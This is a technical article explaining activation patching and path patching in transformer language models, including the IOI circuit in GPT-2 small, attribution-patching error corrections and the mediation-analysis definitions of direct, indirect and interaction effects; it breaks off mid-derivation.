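# Causal abstraction as a theory of what activation patching measures

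## Neural networks as causal systems, and the patching experiment

Activation patching is an experimental technique for finding out how a neural network arrives at its output. A researcher runs the network on one input and saves the numbers that some part of it computes. The researcher then runs the network on a second input, replaces that part's numbers with the saved ones, and records how the output changes. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms a person can follow. Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a simple causal model is a faithful simplification of a more detailed one. Some of the researchers who developed patching have proposed causal abstraction as the theory of what patching measures. In their proposal, the network is the detailed model and a candidate algorithm is the simple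 one. The definition of abstraction then determines what results patching experiments must give if the network implements the algorithm.

### The parts of a transformer

Most patching experiments use transformer language models. These models take text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and output a probability for each possible next token. The model first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and then updates the vector at each position through a stack of layers. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and each head has its own rule for which positions to draw on and what to copy. The layer's MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately, using a matrix multiplication, a non-linear function and a second matrix multiplication.

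Heads and MLPs add to the vector and do not replace it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the update at token position $i$ and layer $l$ as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $a$ is the attention contribution (the sum of what the layer's heads write) and $m$ is the MLP's. Unrolled, the equation gives the state after the last layer as the embedding plus everything that every layer has added at that position. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, describe it, in notation close to that of Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, as the channel that all attention layers and MLPs read from and write to. The terms add up, but they are not independent. Each one is a non-linear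 function of what earlier layers wrote, so a change to one term changes the terms after it.

Here, an activation is the value or vector that a part of the network produces on a given input. A component is any part whose activation a researcher can replace, such as an attention head, an MLP layer, the residual stream at one position, or a single neuron.

After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the tokens' probabilities. The difference between two logits is therefore the logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities. Researchers usually use this logit difference as the metric when a task is a choice between two answers.

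One such task recurs throughout the literature. In indirect object identification (IOI), the network has to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the second clause. Wang and colleagues measured GPT-2 small, a public model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, on 100,000 such sentences. Its logit for the right name exceeded its logit for the wrong one by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and it preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. The behaviour is reliable and the model is small, and a person can write down an algorithm for the task in three lines: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, output the other. That makes IOI a convenient place to ask whether the network does anything of the kind. (Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26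 heads in answer.)

### A causal system with nothing hidden

A causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values, and their mechanisms. Each variable has one mechanism, a function that computes its value from the values of other variables. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) define a hard intervention on such a model as a choice of fixed values for some of the variables. The intervention replaces the mechanisms of those variables with constants and leaves every other mechanism unchanged.

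*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the effect with a small model that adds three numbers. The model computes $S_1 = x + y$, copies $z$ into a variable $w$, and outputs $S_2 = S_1 + w$. On the input (1, 2, 3) the output is 6. If we force $S_1$ to be 9, the output becomes 12, even though $x$ and $y$ are still 1 and 2, because the intervention cuts $S_1$ off from its causes. The new value affects everything downstream of $S_1$ but nothing upstream.

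A neural network fits this definition without idealisation. Its activations are the variables, its layers compute the mechanisms, and overwriting an activation during a run is a hard intervention.

A neural network is an unusual causal system because experimenters can observe an intervention's effect on a single case. In a drug trial, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment, so researchers have to estimate averages over groups. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that networks don't have this problem. An experimenter can run the same sentence through the same model under any intervention and compare the outputs directly. Experimenters can also read and set every activation exactly, so there are no unmeasured variables. They can't do this with brains, economies or the weather.

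Geiger and colleagues (2025) grant that, in an obvious sense, we already know the low-level causal facts about a network, because its weights and activation functions account for every output. A full list of the multiplications that led GPT-2 small to answer "Mary" would be a correct causal explanation, but it would tell someone who asked why the model gave that answer almost nothing. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about the computation graph, which is a complete causal graph of the model but too large to interpret. People want a description that is still true of the network but has far fewer variables, in terms they understand. Activations can be grouped into variables in many ways, and it is easy to tell a plausible story about any one grouping, so researchers use interventions to check such stories.

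### Three runs

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the standard procedure. It needs two inputs. The clean input shows the behaviour under study. The corrupted input is a version altered so that the behaviour disappears or changes. For IOI the clean input can be the sentence above and the corrupted one "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", for which the right answer is "John". The experimenter then runs the model three times:

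1. on the clean input, saving the activations of the components of interest;
2. on the corrupted input, recording the output;
3. on the corrupted input again, with one component's activation overwritten by its saved clean value.

In the third run, the experimenter overwrites only one component. Later layers then compute as usual, with clean information from that component and corrupted information from the rest. Repeating this run for every head, or for every layer and position, shows where an overwrite restores the clean answer.

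To compare components and prompts, Zhang and Nanda normalise the result. With $M$ for the logit difference between the clean answer and the corrupted one,

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A recovery of 1 means that the patch fully restored the clean behaviour, and 0 means that it changed nothing. Suppose the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0 after the patch. Recovery is then 3/6, or 0.5, and the model gives the two names equal logits. Recovery can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. For instance, it is negative when the clean activation pushes the output further from the clean answer. The same fraction works with other measures of the output. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the probability of the correct answer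 instead of the logit difference and expresses recovery as a percentage.

The procedure above, which patches a clean activation into a corrupted run, is called denoising. In noising, the experimenter patches a corrupted activation into a clean run and looks for the patches that break the behaviour. For both directions, some authors call the input whose run is edited the base input, and the input that supplies the activation the source input. The base is the corrupted input in denoising and the clean input in noising.

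The two directions of patching, denoising and noising, need not find the same components. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows why with two toy circuits. In the first, component C passes on the clean answer only if A and B both carry clean information. Denoising A or B alone does nothing, since the other is still corrupted, but noising either one breaks the behaviour. In the second, C needs clean information from only one of the two. Denoising either one restores the behaviour, and noising either one does no damage because the other still carries clean information. An experimenter who used only one direction would miss A and B in one of these circuits.

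In another of their examples, a hypothetical model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a later neuron that responds to the two words together. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean activation already contains the result of everything upstream. Denoising the head alone does not restore it while the "Peace" embedding remains corrupted. Noising the head, the neuron or either embedding disrupts the answer.

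For this reason Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. This wording has become common. For example, *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, lists denoising as a measure of "sufficiency" and noising as a measure of "necessity". These labels need qualification. In the circuit where either A or B is enough, noising one component at a time shows only that neither is necessary while the other is intact.

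### What goes in place of the activation

The experimenter chooses where the new value comes from, and this choice determines what the experiment can detect. When the value comes from another input, patching traces the effects of the differences between the two inputs and cannot detect whatever they share. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark. Patching in activations from the Italian version of the sentence locates the parts that register the language, and may leave the recall of the fact unchanged. Likewise, in IOI, swapping the name in the second clause, as above, changes which name is correct, while replacing all the names with three unrelated ones removes the repetition on which the task depends.

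Other methods don't need a second sentence. Meng and colleagues make the corrupted run by adding random noise to the input embeddings of the words that name the subject, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings, and then restore clean activations one at a time. Each patched value is still one that the model computed. By 2024 Heimersheim and Nanda thought the noise method had largely gone out of use, though *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* follows it.

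Zero ablation, the simplest way to delete a component, replaces its activation with zeros. Wang and colleagues observe that zero is an arbitrary value, because later parts of the network may rely on the component's average output as a constant. They found the results noisy and used mean ablation instead, which substitutes an average activation. Averaging over many sentences removes the information that varies between them, such as which name a head is writing, and preserves what is constant, such as the fact that it is writing a name. What is removed therefore depends on which sentences are averaged. Wang and colleagues used sentences with three different names, because an average over IOI sentences would have kept the information that a name occurs twice.

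### Where the experiment came from

Mueller and colleagues trace the first hints of the approach to 2017 and 2018, when researchers began to force individual neurons on or off and to edit activations. They credit Vig and colleagues with making it widely known in 2020, in a study of gender bias. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%; after "The man said that", the figures were 2.4% and 31.5%. To find out which components carried this effect, Vig and colleagues ran the nurse sentence with a single neuron, or a group of them, set to the value it takes in the man sentence. They took the idea from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides the effect of a treatment into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. They reported the first part, which the field calls the natural indirect effect.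 In a related experiment on pronouns, altering ten of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads had as large an effect as altering all of them.

In the same year, Geiger, Richardson and Potts used almost the same operation for a different purpose in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020). Their network, a version of the language model BERT, predicted whether one sentence follows from another. An algorithm for their data works out how the two words that differ are related (everyone who dances moves) and reverses the relation if the sentences contain "not" (whoever does not move does not dance). If the network stored that relation in some vector, then copying the vector from one example into another, which they called an interchange intervention, should change the network's output exactly when copying the relation changes the algorithm's output.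 They chose the most promising of 36 locations and carried out about 7 million swaps there, one for every pair of examples. The network and the algorithm agreed on every swap within each of four subsets of the data, the largest with 98 of the 2,678 examples. Subsets of that size would almost never arise by chance, but they cover a small part of the task, and the paper described the method as "not yet formally grounded". Geiger and colleagues provided that grounding in their 2021 paper by connecting interchange interventions to an existing definition of causal abstraction.

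In 2022, Meng and colleagues applied patching to factual recall and called the method causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 1,000 factual prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", whose answer is "Seattle". Adding noise to the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Based on this and similar measurements, they argued that MLPs in the middle layers store the model's facts.

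The operation has since acquired several names, including resample ablation, and the variety hides a difference in aim. Vig and Meng and their colleagues wanted to measure the size of an effect, while Geiger and colleagues wanted to test whether the network's output matched a prediction in each case.

A theory of activation patching has to serve both aims, so it must answer three questions. The first is what quantity a patching score estimates. The 8.7 points measure the effect of restoring a state while the rest of the network was still processing a garbled subject, and the toy circuits show that the effect could differ in a clean run. The second is when patching results establish that a network implements an algorithm, and whether agreement on 98 examples is a small piece of such evidence or something weaker. The third is what can make a good score misleading, since every patched run puts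 the network into a combination of activations that ordinary inputs may never produce.

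## From components to paths: path patching and circuits

Patching a component changes its output for every later component at once. Suppose overwriting a head in layer 5 of GPT-2 small makes the model answer incorrectly. The head may affect the logits directly, through a head in layer 8 that uses its output, or both. The patching score combines these effects into a single number. To test whether a particular later component uses the head's output, an experimenter has to change what that component receives from the head and leave what the others receive from it unchanged.

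### Editing a single connection

The residual stream makes this possible because each component's input is a sum, apart from a rescaling step called layer normalisation. An experimenter can replace one term of that sum, a chosen sender's output, with its value on another input, and do so only in the copy that goes to a chosen receiver.

Attention heads read the stream in three ways, and an experimenter can edit each one separately. A head computes a query from the current position and a key from that position and each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives that key's position (the more it "attends" to it). The head also computes a value vector for each position and writes the weighted sum of these vectors to the stream. Editing queries or keys changes which positions the head draws on, and editing values changes what it copies from them.

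Wang and colleagues built a procedure on this, which they called path patching. It takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the source input and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on the base input and save the same outputs.
3. Run it on the base input again, with the sender set to its source value and every other head frozen at its base value. Record the input that the receiver would now get, for example its query.
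4. Run it on the base input once more, replacing only the receiver's input with the recorded one. Everything else, including the sender, computes as usual.

The score for the path from sender to receiver is the change in the fourth run's output. If the third run didn't freeze the heads between the two, they would respond to the sender's new output and also pass the change on to the receiver. The MLPs are still recomputed in that run, so a "direct" path in Wang and colleagues' sense can pass through MLPs but not through other attention heads.

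A small example network has an input $x$ and four nodes: $A = x$, $B = 2A$, $C = A \times B$ and the output $Y = A + B + C$. The sender is $A$, the receiver is $C$, and $B$ lies between them. The base input is 1 and the source input is 3.

| Run | A | B | C | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source input | 3 | 6 | 18 | 27 |
| Base input | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Base input, A patched, B frozen | 3 | 2 | 6 | not used |
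| Base input, only C replaced | 1 | 2 | 6 | 9 |

Ordinary patching of $A$ would raise the output from 5 to 27, since every other node depends on $A$. Patching only the direct path from $A$ to $C$ changes the output by 4. Patching only the path from $A$ through $B$ to $C$ also changes it by 4, but patching both paths changes it by 16, because $C$ multiplies its inputs.

In the formal theory, path patching is an interchange intervention inside another one. Geiger and colleagues define a recursive interchange intervention as one that sets a variable to the value it would take on some input while another interchange intervention is in force. Here the inner intervention sets $A$ to its value on input 3 and $B$ to its value on input 1. The outer one sets $C$ to what it would then be on input 1:

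$$C \leftarrow C_{\,x=1,\;A=3,\;B=2} = 6$$

Geiger and colleagues give ordinary interchange interventions depth 0, so this one has depth 1. The nesting matters because $C$ is not 6 on either of the two inputs, so no ordinary swap between them could have produced that value.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They write out the network's function in full and give each path its own copy of the input. For a network with two residual layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, this gives

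$$G(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

With the same input in all four places, $G$ is the original network. To test whether $f_1$ uses the output of $f_0$, an experimenter sets $x_3$ to the source input and the rest to the base input. Wang and colleagues patch one path and look for a drop in performance, while Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues patch every path that should be unimportant under a hypothesis and check that the output stays the same.

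### How the IOI circuit was found

Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace the IOI behaviour backwards from the logits. Their base inputs were IOI sentences, and each source input was the same sentence with three unrelated names. They averaged the change in logit difference over more than 200 such pairs.

Wang and colleagues first patched the direct path from each head, at the final position, to the logits. Few heads had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer 9, head 6, and so on, counting from zero) lowered the logit difference sharply, and patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. The first three heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the right name, "Mary" in the running example. To check that these heads copy names in general, they took the residual stream's state at a name, applied the matrix that determines what a head writes, and converted the result to logits.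 The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They called the three heads name movers.

If these heads copy whatever they attend to, the next thing to explain is why they attend to "Mary" and not "John". So Wang and colleagues took the name movers' queries as the receiver and found four heads that influence them. With all four patched, the name movers' attention shifted from "Mary" towards the first "John". These S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry two kinds of information: which name to avoid, and the position where it first occurred. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from sentences that preserved, scrambled or reversed each signal. The resulting logit difference was roughly

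$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

where each $S$ is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for an unrelated name. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as the name itself.

Two further steps back, through the S-inhibition heads' values and then the induction heads' keys, led to the early layers. Induction heads were already known from other work. After a sequence like "A B … A" they raise the probability of B, with the help of an earlier head that marks B as preceded by A. In IOI they turned out to do something else, supplying a pointer to the place where "John" first appeared. The full circuit has 26 heads:

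| Group | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy a name to the position after it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Signal at the second "John" that the name has occurred, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal by a different route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Bring the signal to the final position and steer the name movers away from "John" |
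| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute to the answer when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident when they knocked out all three name movers together to check for missed copies. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching with those heads still knocked out, heads that had contributed little before now had the largest direct effects, and head 10.7 had switched from lowering the logit difference to raising it. Four of the eight backup heads behave much like ordinary name movers. The other four vary, and one of them mostly copies the wrong name. Wang and colleagues guess that training with dropout, which randomly disables parts of the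 network, selected for this redundancy, but they did not test this. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) attribute the backup heads' low scores in single-head patching to a negative interaction with the rest of the network.

### Faithful, complete and minimal

The backup heads show that a circuit can reproduce a behaviour and still leave out parts that matter. Wang and colleagues therefore set three criteria. Let $F$ be the average logit difference, $N$ the whole network and $C$ the circuit. To compute $F(C)$, they replace every head outside the circuit with its mean activation. Writing $C \setminus K$ for the circuit without a set of heads $K$, the criteria are:

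- Faithfulness: $|F(N) - F(C)|$ is small.
- Completeness: $|F(C \setminus K) - F(N \setminus K)|$ is small for every set $K$ of heads in the circuit.
- Minimality: for every head $v$ in the circuit there is some $K$ for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

Suppose a network contains two identical sub-circuits, either of which is enough to give the answer. One alone is faithful but not complete, because knocking it out leaves the proposed circuit empty, while the full network can still produce the answer using the other. The pair together is complete. Removing a head from one sub-circuit has no effect until the other is gone, so the minimality test allows a prior knockout, and under that test the pair is also minimal.

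The IOI circuit did well on faithfulness. Its logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so it retained 87% of the performance. All 26 heads passed the minimality test, though some contributed only about 1% of the original logit difference. Completeness results were mixed. Knocking out random sets of heads or whole functional groups affected the circuit and the full model about equally. However, a greedy search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal made the two differ by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the full model's original logit difference. One such set was heads 2.2, 5.5, 5.8, 9.6 and 9.9. These sets included heads from different functional groups, and Wang and colleagues could not say what the circuit was missing.

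For comparison, they built a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, but random and group knockouts quickly showed that it was incomplete, so choosing by faithfulness alone would have meant choosing the worse explanation. The faithfulness measure also compares averages, so errors in opposite directions on different sentences can cancel, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out.

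The circuit's 26 heads also need the MLPs to perform the task. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running throughout, and knocking out all those after the first layer turned the logit difference negative, to −1.1.

On this account, the model finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, so repeating both names should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model rank the wrong name above the correct one 23% of the time, against 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

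### Attribution patching

A search like this needs a separate run for every candidate. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024, and both have far more neurons and paths than heads. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2023, estimates the effect of patching each component individually, using one backward pass for all of them. A backward pass is the computation that produces gradients in training.

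Let $M(a)$ be the output metric as a function of one component's activation $a$, with the rest of the setup fixed, and let $\delta$ be the change that the patch makes to $a$. The true effect is $\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a)$. Attribution patching follows the slope at $a$ in a straight line:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

In the four-node network, the output as a function of $A$ is $3A + 2A^2$. At the base value $A = 1$ the slope is 7, and the patch raises $A$ by 2, so the estimated effect is $7 \times 2 = 14$, while the true effect is 22. All of the error comes from the multiplication at $C$, downstream of the patch.

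*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces errors in real networks to a similar cause. Earlier corrections were based on the curvature of the patched component itself. Zhang and Wang found that, for MLP neurons in three model families, the curvature of the metric through the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times larger than this local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. Corrections based on the local curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

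Their own correction adds the next term of the Taylor expansion:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{corrected}} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $M$. It is too large to compute in full, but the product $H\delta$ takes only one more backward pass. In the toy network the extra term is 8, which makes the estimate exact. If this term is large relative to the first estimate, the first estimate may be inaccurate. In the toy network the ratio is 8/14, or 0.57. In tests on Pythia-410M, flagging ratios above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

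When the patch is large, even the second-order estimate can overshoot. Zhang and Wang then divide the patch into several small steps and correct each one. The table gives their average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | First order | Second order | Second order, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
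| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual prompts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual prompts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

The stepwise correction removes most of the error on IOI in two of the three models, but most of the error remains on factual prompts. Anyone ranking components for factual recall therefore still needs to run real patches on the leading candidates.

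Such errors can change which heads enter a circuit. Head 4.11 ranks 7th of 144 on IOI by its true effect of 0.77. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.17 and ranked the head 27th; the single-step correction moved it up to 12th. But the correction can only bring an estimate closer to the result of an exact patch, and exact single-head patches missed the backup name movers.

### What a circuit claim states

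A circuit claim is a claim that certain parts of a model are enough to produce a behaviour on a given set of inputs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues grade such claims by patching all the other paths and measuring the share of the behaviour that remains. They tested the standard account of induction in a two-layer transformer without MLPs. On their scale, a hypothesis scores 0% if it does no better than assuming that the two induction heads are irrelevant, and 100% if it reproduces the model's loss on every example. The standard account scored 28.2%. Adding paths by which the heads read a token indirectly, through the first layer, raised the score to 48.6%, and allowing for matches of several tokens raised it to 55.2%.

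They then looked at the words on which the hypothesis still failed, and found that one of the two heads also raised the probability of words that tend to recur, whatever had preceded them. Adding paths for that behaviour to the hypothesis increased the score to 73.5%. The textbook mechanism accounted for less than a third of what the heads did in this model.

A high score would still not show that the list of parts is complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour decided by majority vote among identical components. With five components, a circuit containing any three reproduces the output perfectly and so gets a perfect score. The claim also doesn't extend to other inputs. In the sentences that repeat "Mary", the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", a pattern that never arose in the data used to find the IOI circuit.

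Path patching alone does not show what a model's parts compute. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define localisation as finding which parts matter for a behaviour, regardless of what those parts compute. *The Same But Different* (2024), a comparison of models trained in different languages, likewise holds that path patching alone only identifies important heads. The names in the IOI table rest on other evidence, such as attention patterns and the copying test, and renaming a head would not change its patching score. For example, Zhang and Wang call head 4.11 a duplicate-token head, while Wang and colleagues list it as a previous-token head because it attends to the preceding token even in random text.

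Some of the roles are also less certain than the table suggests. Wang and colleagues did not examine the weights to confirm that the duplicate-token heads detect repetition by comparing tokens, and they could not explain the attention patterns of the S-inhibition heads. To test a role by patching, a researcher has to state what information the component carries and predict how the output should change when that information changes.

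## What a single patch estimates: indirect effects and interactions

An exact patch can go in either direction, and the two results may be far apart, though tests of attribution patching treat the result of an exact patch as a component's true effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched head 4.11 of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI sentences. Putting the head's corrupted activation into the clean run lowered the logit difference by 0.451 on average, the seventh-largest effect among the 144 heads. Putting its clean activation into the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 0.001, which placed the head 62nd. Both measurements are correct, but they estimate different quantities. Causal mediation analysis, the branch of statistics from which Vig and colleagues took their method, has names for both quantities and for the difference between them.

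### Direct and indirect effects

Statisticians call the intermediate variable the mediator. *Decomposition of the Total Effect for Two Mediators* (Gao, Li and Luo, 2020) examines how alcohol affects blood pressure through body mass index. Alcohol is the treatment, and body mass index is one of the mediators. The direct effect is fairly easy to define as the change in blood pressure when drinking changes and body mass index is held constant. The indirect effect is harder to define, because there is no variable an experimenter could hold constant to block only the direct route. For a time, statisticians doubted that the term "indirect effect" meant anything measurable.

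Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) defines the indirect effect as the change in outcome when the treatment stays at its baseline and the mediator takes the value it would have had under the treatment. If the treatment is drinking and the mediator is body mass index, a person who doesn't drink gets the body mass index they would have had as a drinker. Nobody can arrange this for a real person, so statisticians have to infer the result from population data, under assumptions that *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) calls possibly too restrictive for many uses in the health sciences. In a neural network, an experimenter can make this change directly with an activation patch.

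To carry the definitions over, let $a$ be the clean input and $a'$ the corrupted one. (In the formula for attribution patching, $a$ was an activation; here it is an input.) The treatment is the change from $a'$ to $a$, the mediator is a component $M$, and the outcome is a metric $Y$ such as the logit difference. $M(a)$ is the component's activation on the clean input, and $Y(a', M(a))$ is the output when the network runs on the corrupted input with that activation patched in. Four runs then define four effects:

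| Effect | Definition | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect (TE) | $Y(a) - Y(a')$ | The whole input |
| Pure indirect effect (PIE) | $Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$ | Only $M$, while the rest of the network processes the corrupted input |
| Natural indirect effect (NIE) | $Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$ | Only $M$, while the rest of the network processes the clean input |
| Pure direct effect (PDE) | $Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a')$ | Everything except $M$ |

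Denoising measures the PIE and noising measures the NIE. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{INT} = \text{NIE} - \text{PIE} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

This is the interaction term, the part of the noising effect that depends jointly on the component and on the state of the rest of the network. The same four outputs also split up the total effect:

$$\text{TE} = \text{PIE} + \text{PDE} + \text{INT}$$

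We can check this on the four-node network from the discussion of path patching, which computes $A = x$, $B = 2A$, $C = A \times B$ and $Y = A + B + C$. The clean input is 3, the corrupted input is 1, and we patch $B$.

| Run | A | B | C | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3 | 6 | 18 | 27 |
| Corrupted | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Denoising: corrupted run, clean B | 1 | 6 | 6 | 13 |
| Noising: clean run, corrupted B | 3 | 2 | 6 | 11 |

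The PIE is 13 − 5 = 8 and the NIE is 27 − 11 = 16, so the interaction is 16 − 8 = 8. The PIE, the interaction and the PDE of 6 sum to the total effect of 22. The interaction comes entirely from $C$, which multiplies $B$ by $A$, so raising $B$ by 4 adds more to the output when $A$ is 3 than when it is 1.

The recovery score that Zhang and Nanda use for denoising is PIE divided by TE. Meng and colleagues' causal tracing is also a denoising experiment, so the 8.7 points they recovered at layer 15 are the PIE, out of a TE of 18.6. The other 9.9 points are the sum of the PDE and the interaction, which denoising cannot separate. Separating them requires the fourth run, which puts the corrupted state into the clean sentence.

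Different authors use these names for different quantities. Robins and Greenland defined "pure" effects in 1992, and Pearl relabelled them "natural". In Pearl's formula, which *Direct and Indirect Effects: An Information Theoretic Perspective* (2019) restates, the natural indirect effect keeps the treatment at its baseline, so it is the PIE in the table above. Vaidyanathan and colleagues and Gao and colleagues use the phrase for the indirect effect with the treatment applied. If the treatment in Vig and colleagues' gender-bias experiment is the change from "nurse" to "man", the natural indirect effect they reported is a PIE here. The interaction term doesn't have this ambiguity, because swapping $a$ and $a'$ in its formula leaves it unchanged.

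All of these definitions require the patched value to be one the component takes on some actual input. Mean ablation, which Wang and colleagues used for their knockouts, inserts an average that may not occur on any input, so it yields neither a PIE nor an interaction term.

### The route around a component

An interaction needs a second route from the input to the output, and the residual stream provides one for every component, because components only add to it. Suppose a head adds $h$ to the stream, and $r$ is everything else in the stream at that point, which includes the embeddings, the output of earlier layers and the output of the other heads in the same layer. Later layers receive only the sum $r + h$. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call $r$ the head's bypass. An MLP's bypass is the stream that flows past it.

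If $h$ is the component's output, $r$ is the rest of the residual stream, and primes mark values on the corrupted input, the later layers receive $r + h$ in the clean run and $r' + h'$ in the corrupted run. Denoising gives them $r' + h$, so clean information reaches the output only through the component. Noising gives them $r + h'$, which removes clean information from the component and leaves it everywhere else. The two would agree if the later layers' response to $h$ did not depend on $r$, but it generally does, because those layers contain attention, non-linear functions and normalisation.

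An experimenter can avoid the bypass by patching the entire residual stream after some layer, at every token position. No information flows around the patch, so patching in either direction measures the total effect, but the result doesn't show what each component contributed.

### What the gates measure

We can now compute exact scores for Heimersheim and Nanda's two toy circuits. C needs clean information from both A and B in one circuit, and from either in the other. We write 1 for clean information and 0 for corrupted, and patch only A. The third row shows a gate that adds its inputs.

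| Gate | Clean output | Corrupted output | After denoising A | After noising A | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| A OR B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A + B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For the AND gate, the NIE of 1 is entirely interaction. For the OR gate, the NIE of 0 is the sum of a PIE of 1 and an interaction of −1, so it doesn't mean that A is irrelevant.

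Heimersheim and Nanda expect AND structures where one component depends on another earlier in the network, and OR structures where components work in parallel, as backup heads do. Choosing prompts that differ in fewer respects makes denoising more sensitive and noising less so, because fewer components then need clean activations at once to restore the answer.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) extends the argument from single components to whole circuits. In its analysis, noising finds every input of an AND gate but not of an OR gate. Denoising does the reverse, and both find every input of an adder. The smallest circuit that maximises faithfulness includes all the inputs of every AND gate but only one input of each OR gate, since one is enough to produce the output. The smallest circuit that maximises completeness includes all the inputs of every OR gate but only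 one input of each AND gate. A search that optimises either score can therefore leave out real connections.

### A bound on the interaction

Components of real networks are not logic gates, so it matters how large the interaction can get. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the corrupted and the clean input, $\delta_B$ the change in its bypass, and $\Psi$ the function that turns the residual stream at that point into the output metric. The four runs correspond to four values of the stream, which form the corners of a parallelogram $P$ with sides $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$. Vaidyanathan and colleagues integrate the second derivative of $\Psi$ over this parallelogram and get

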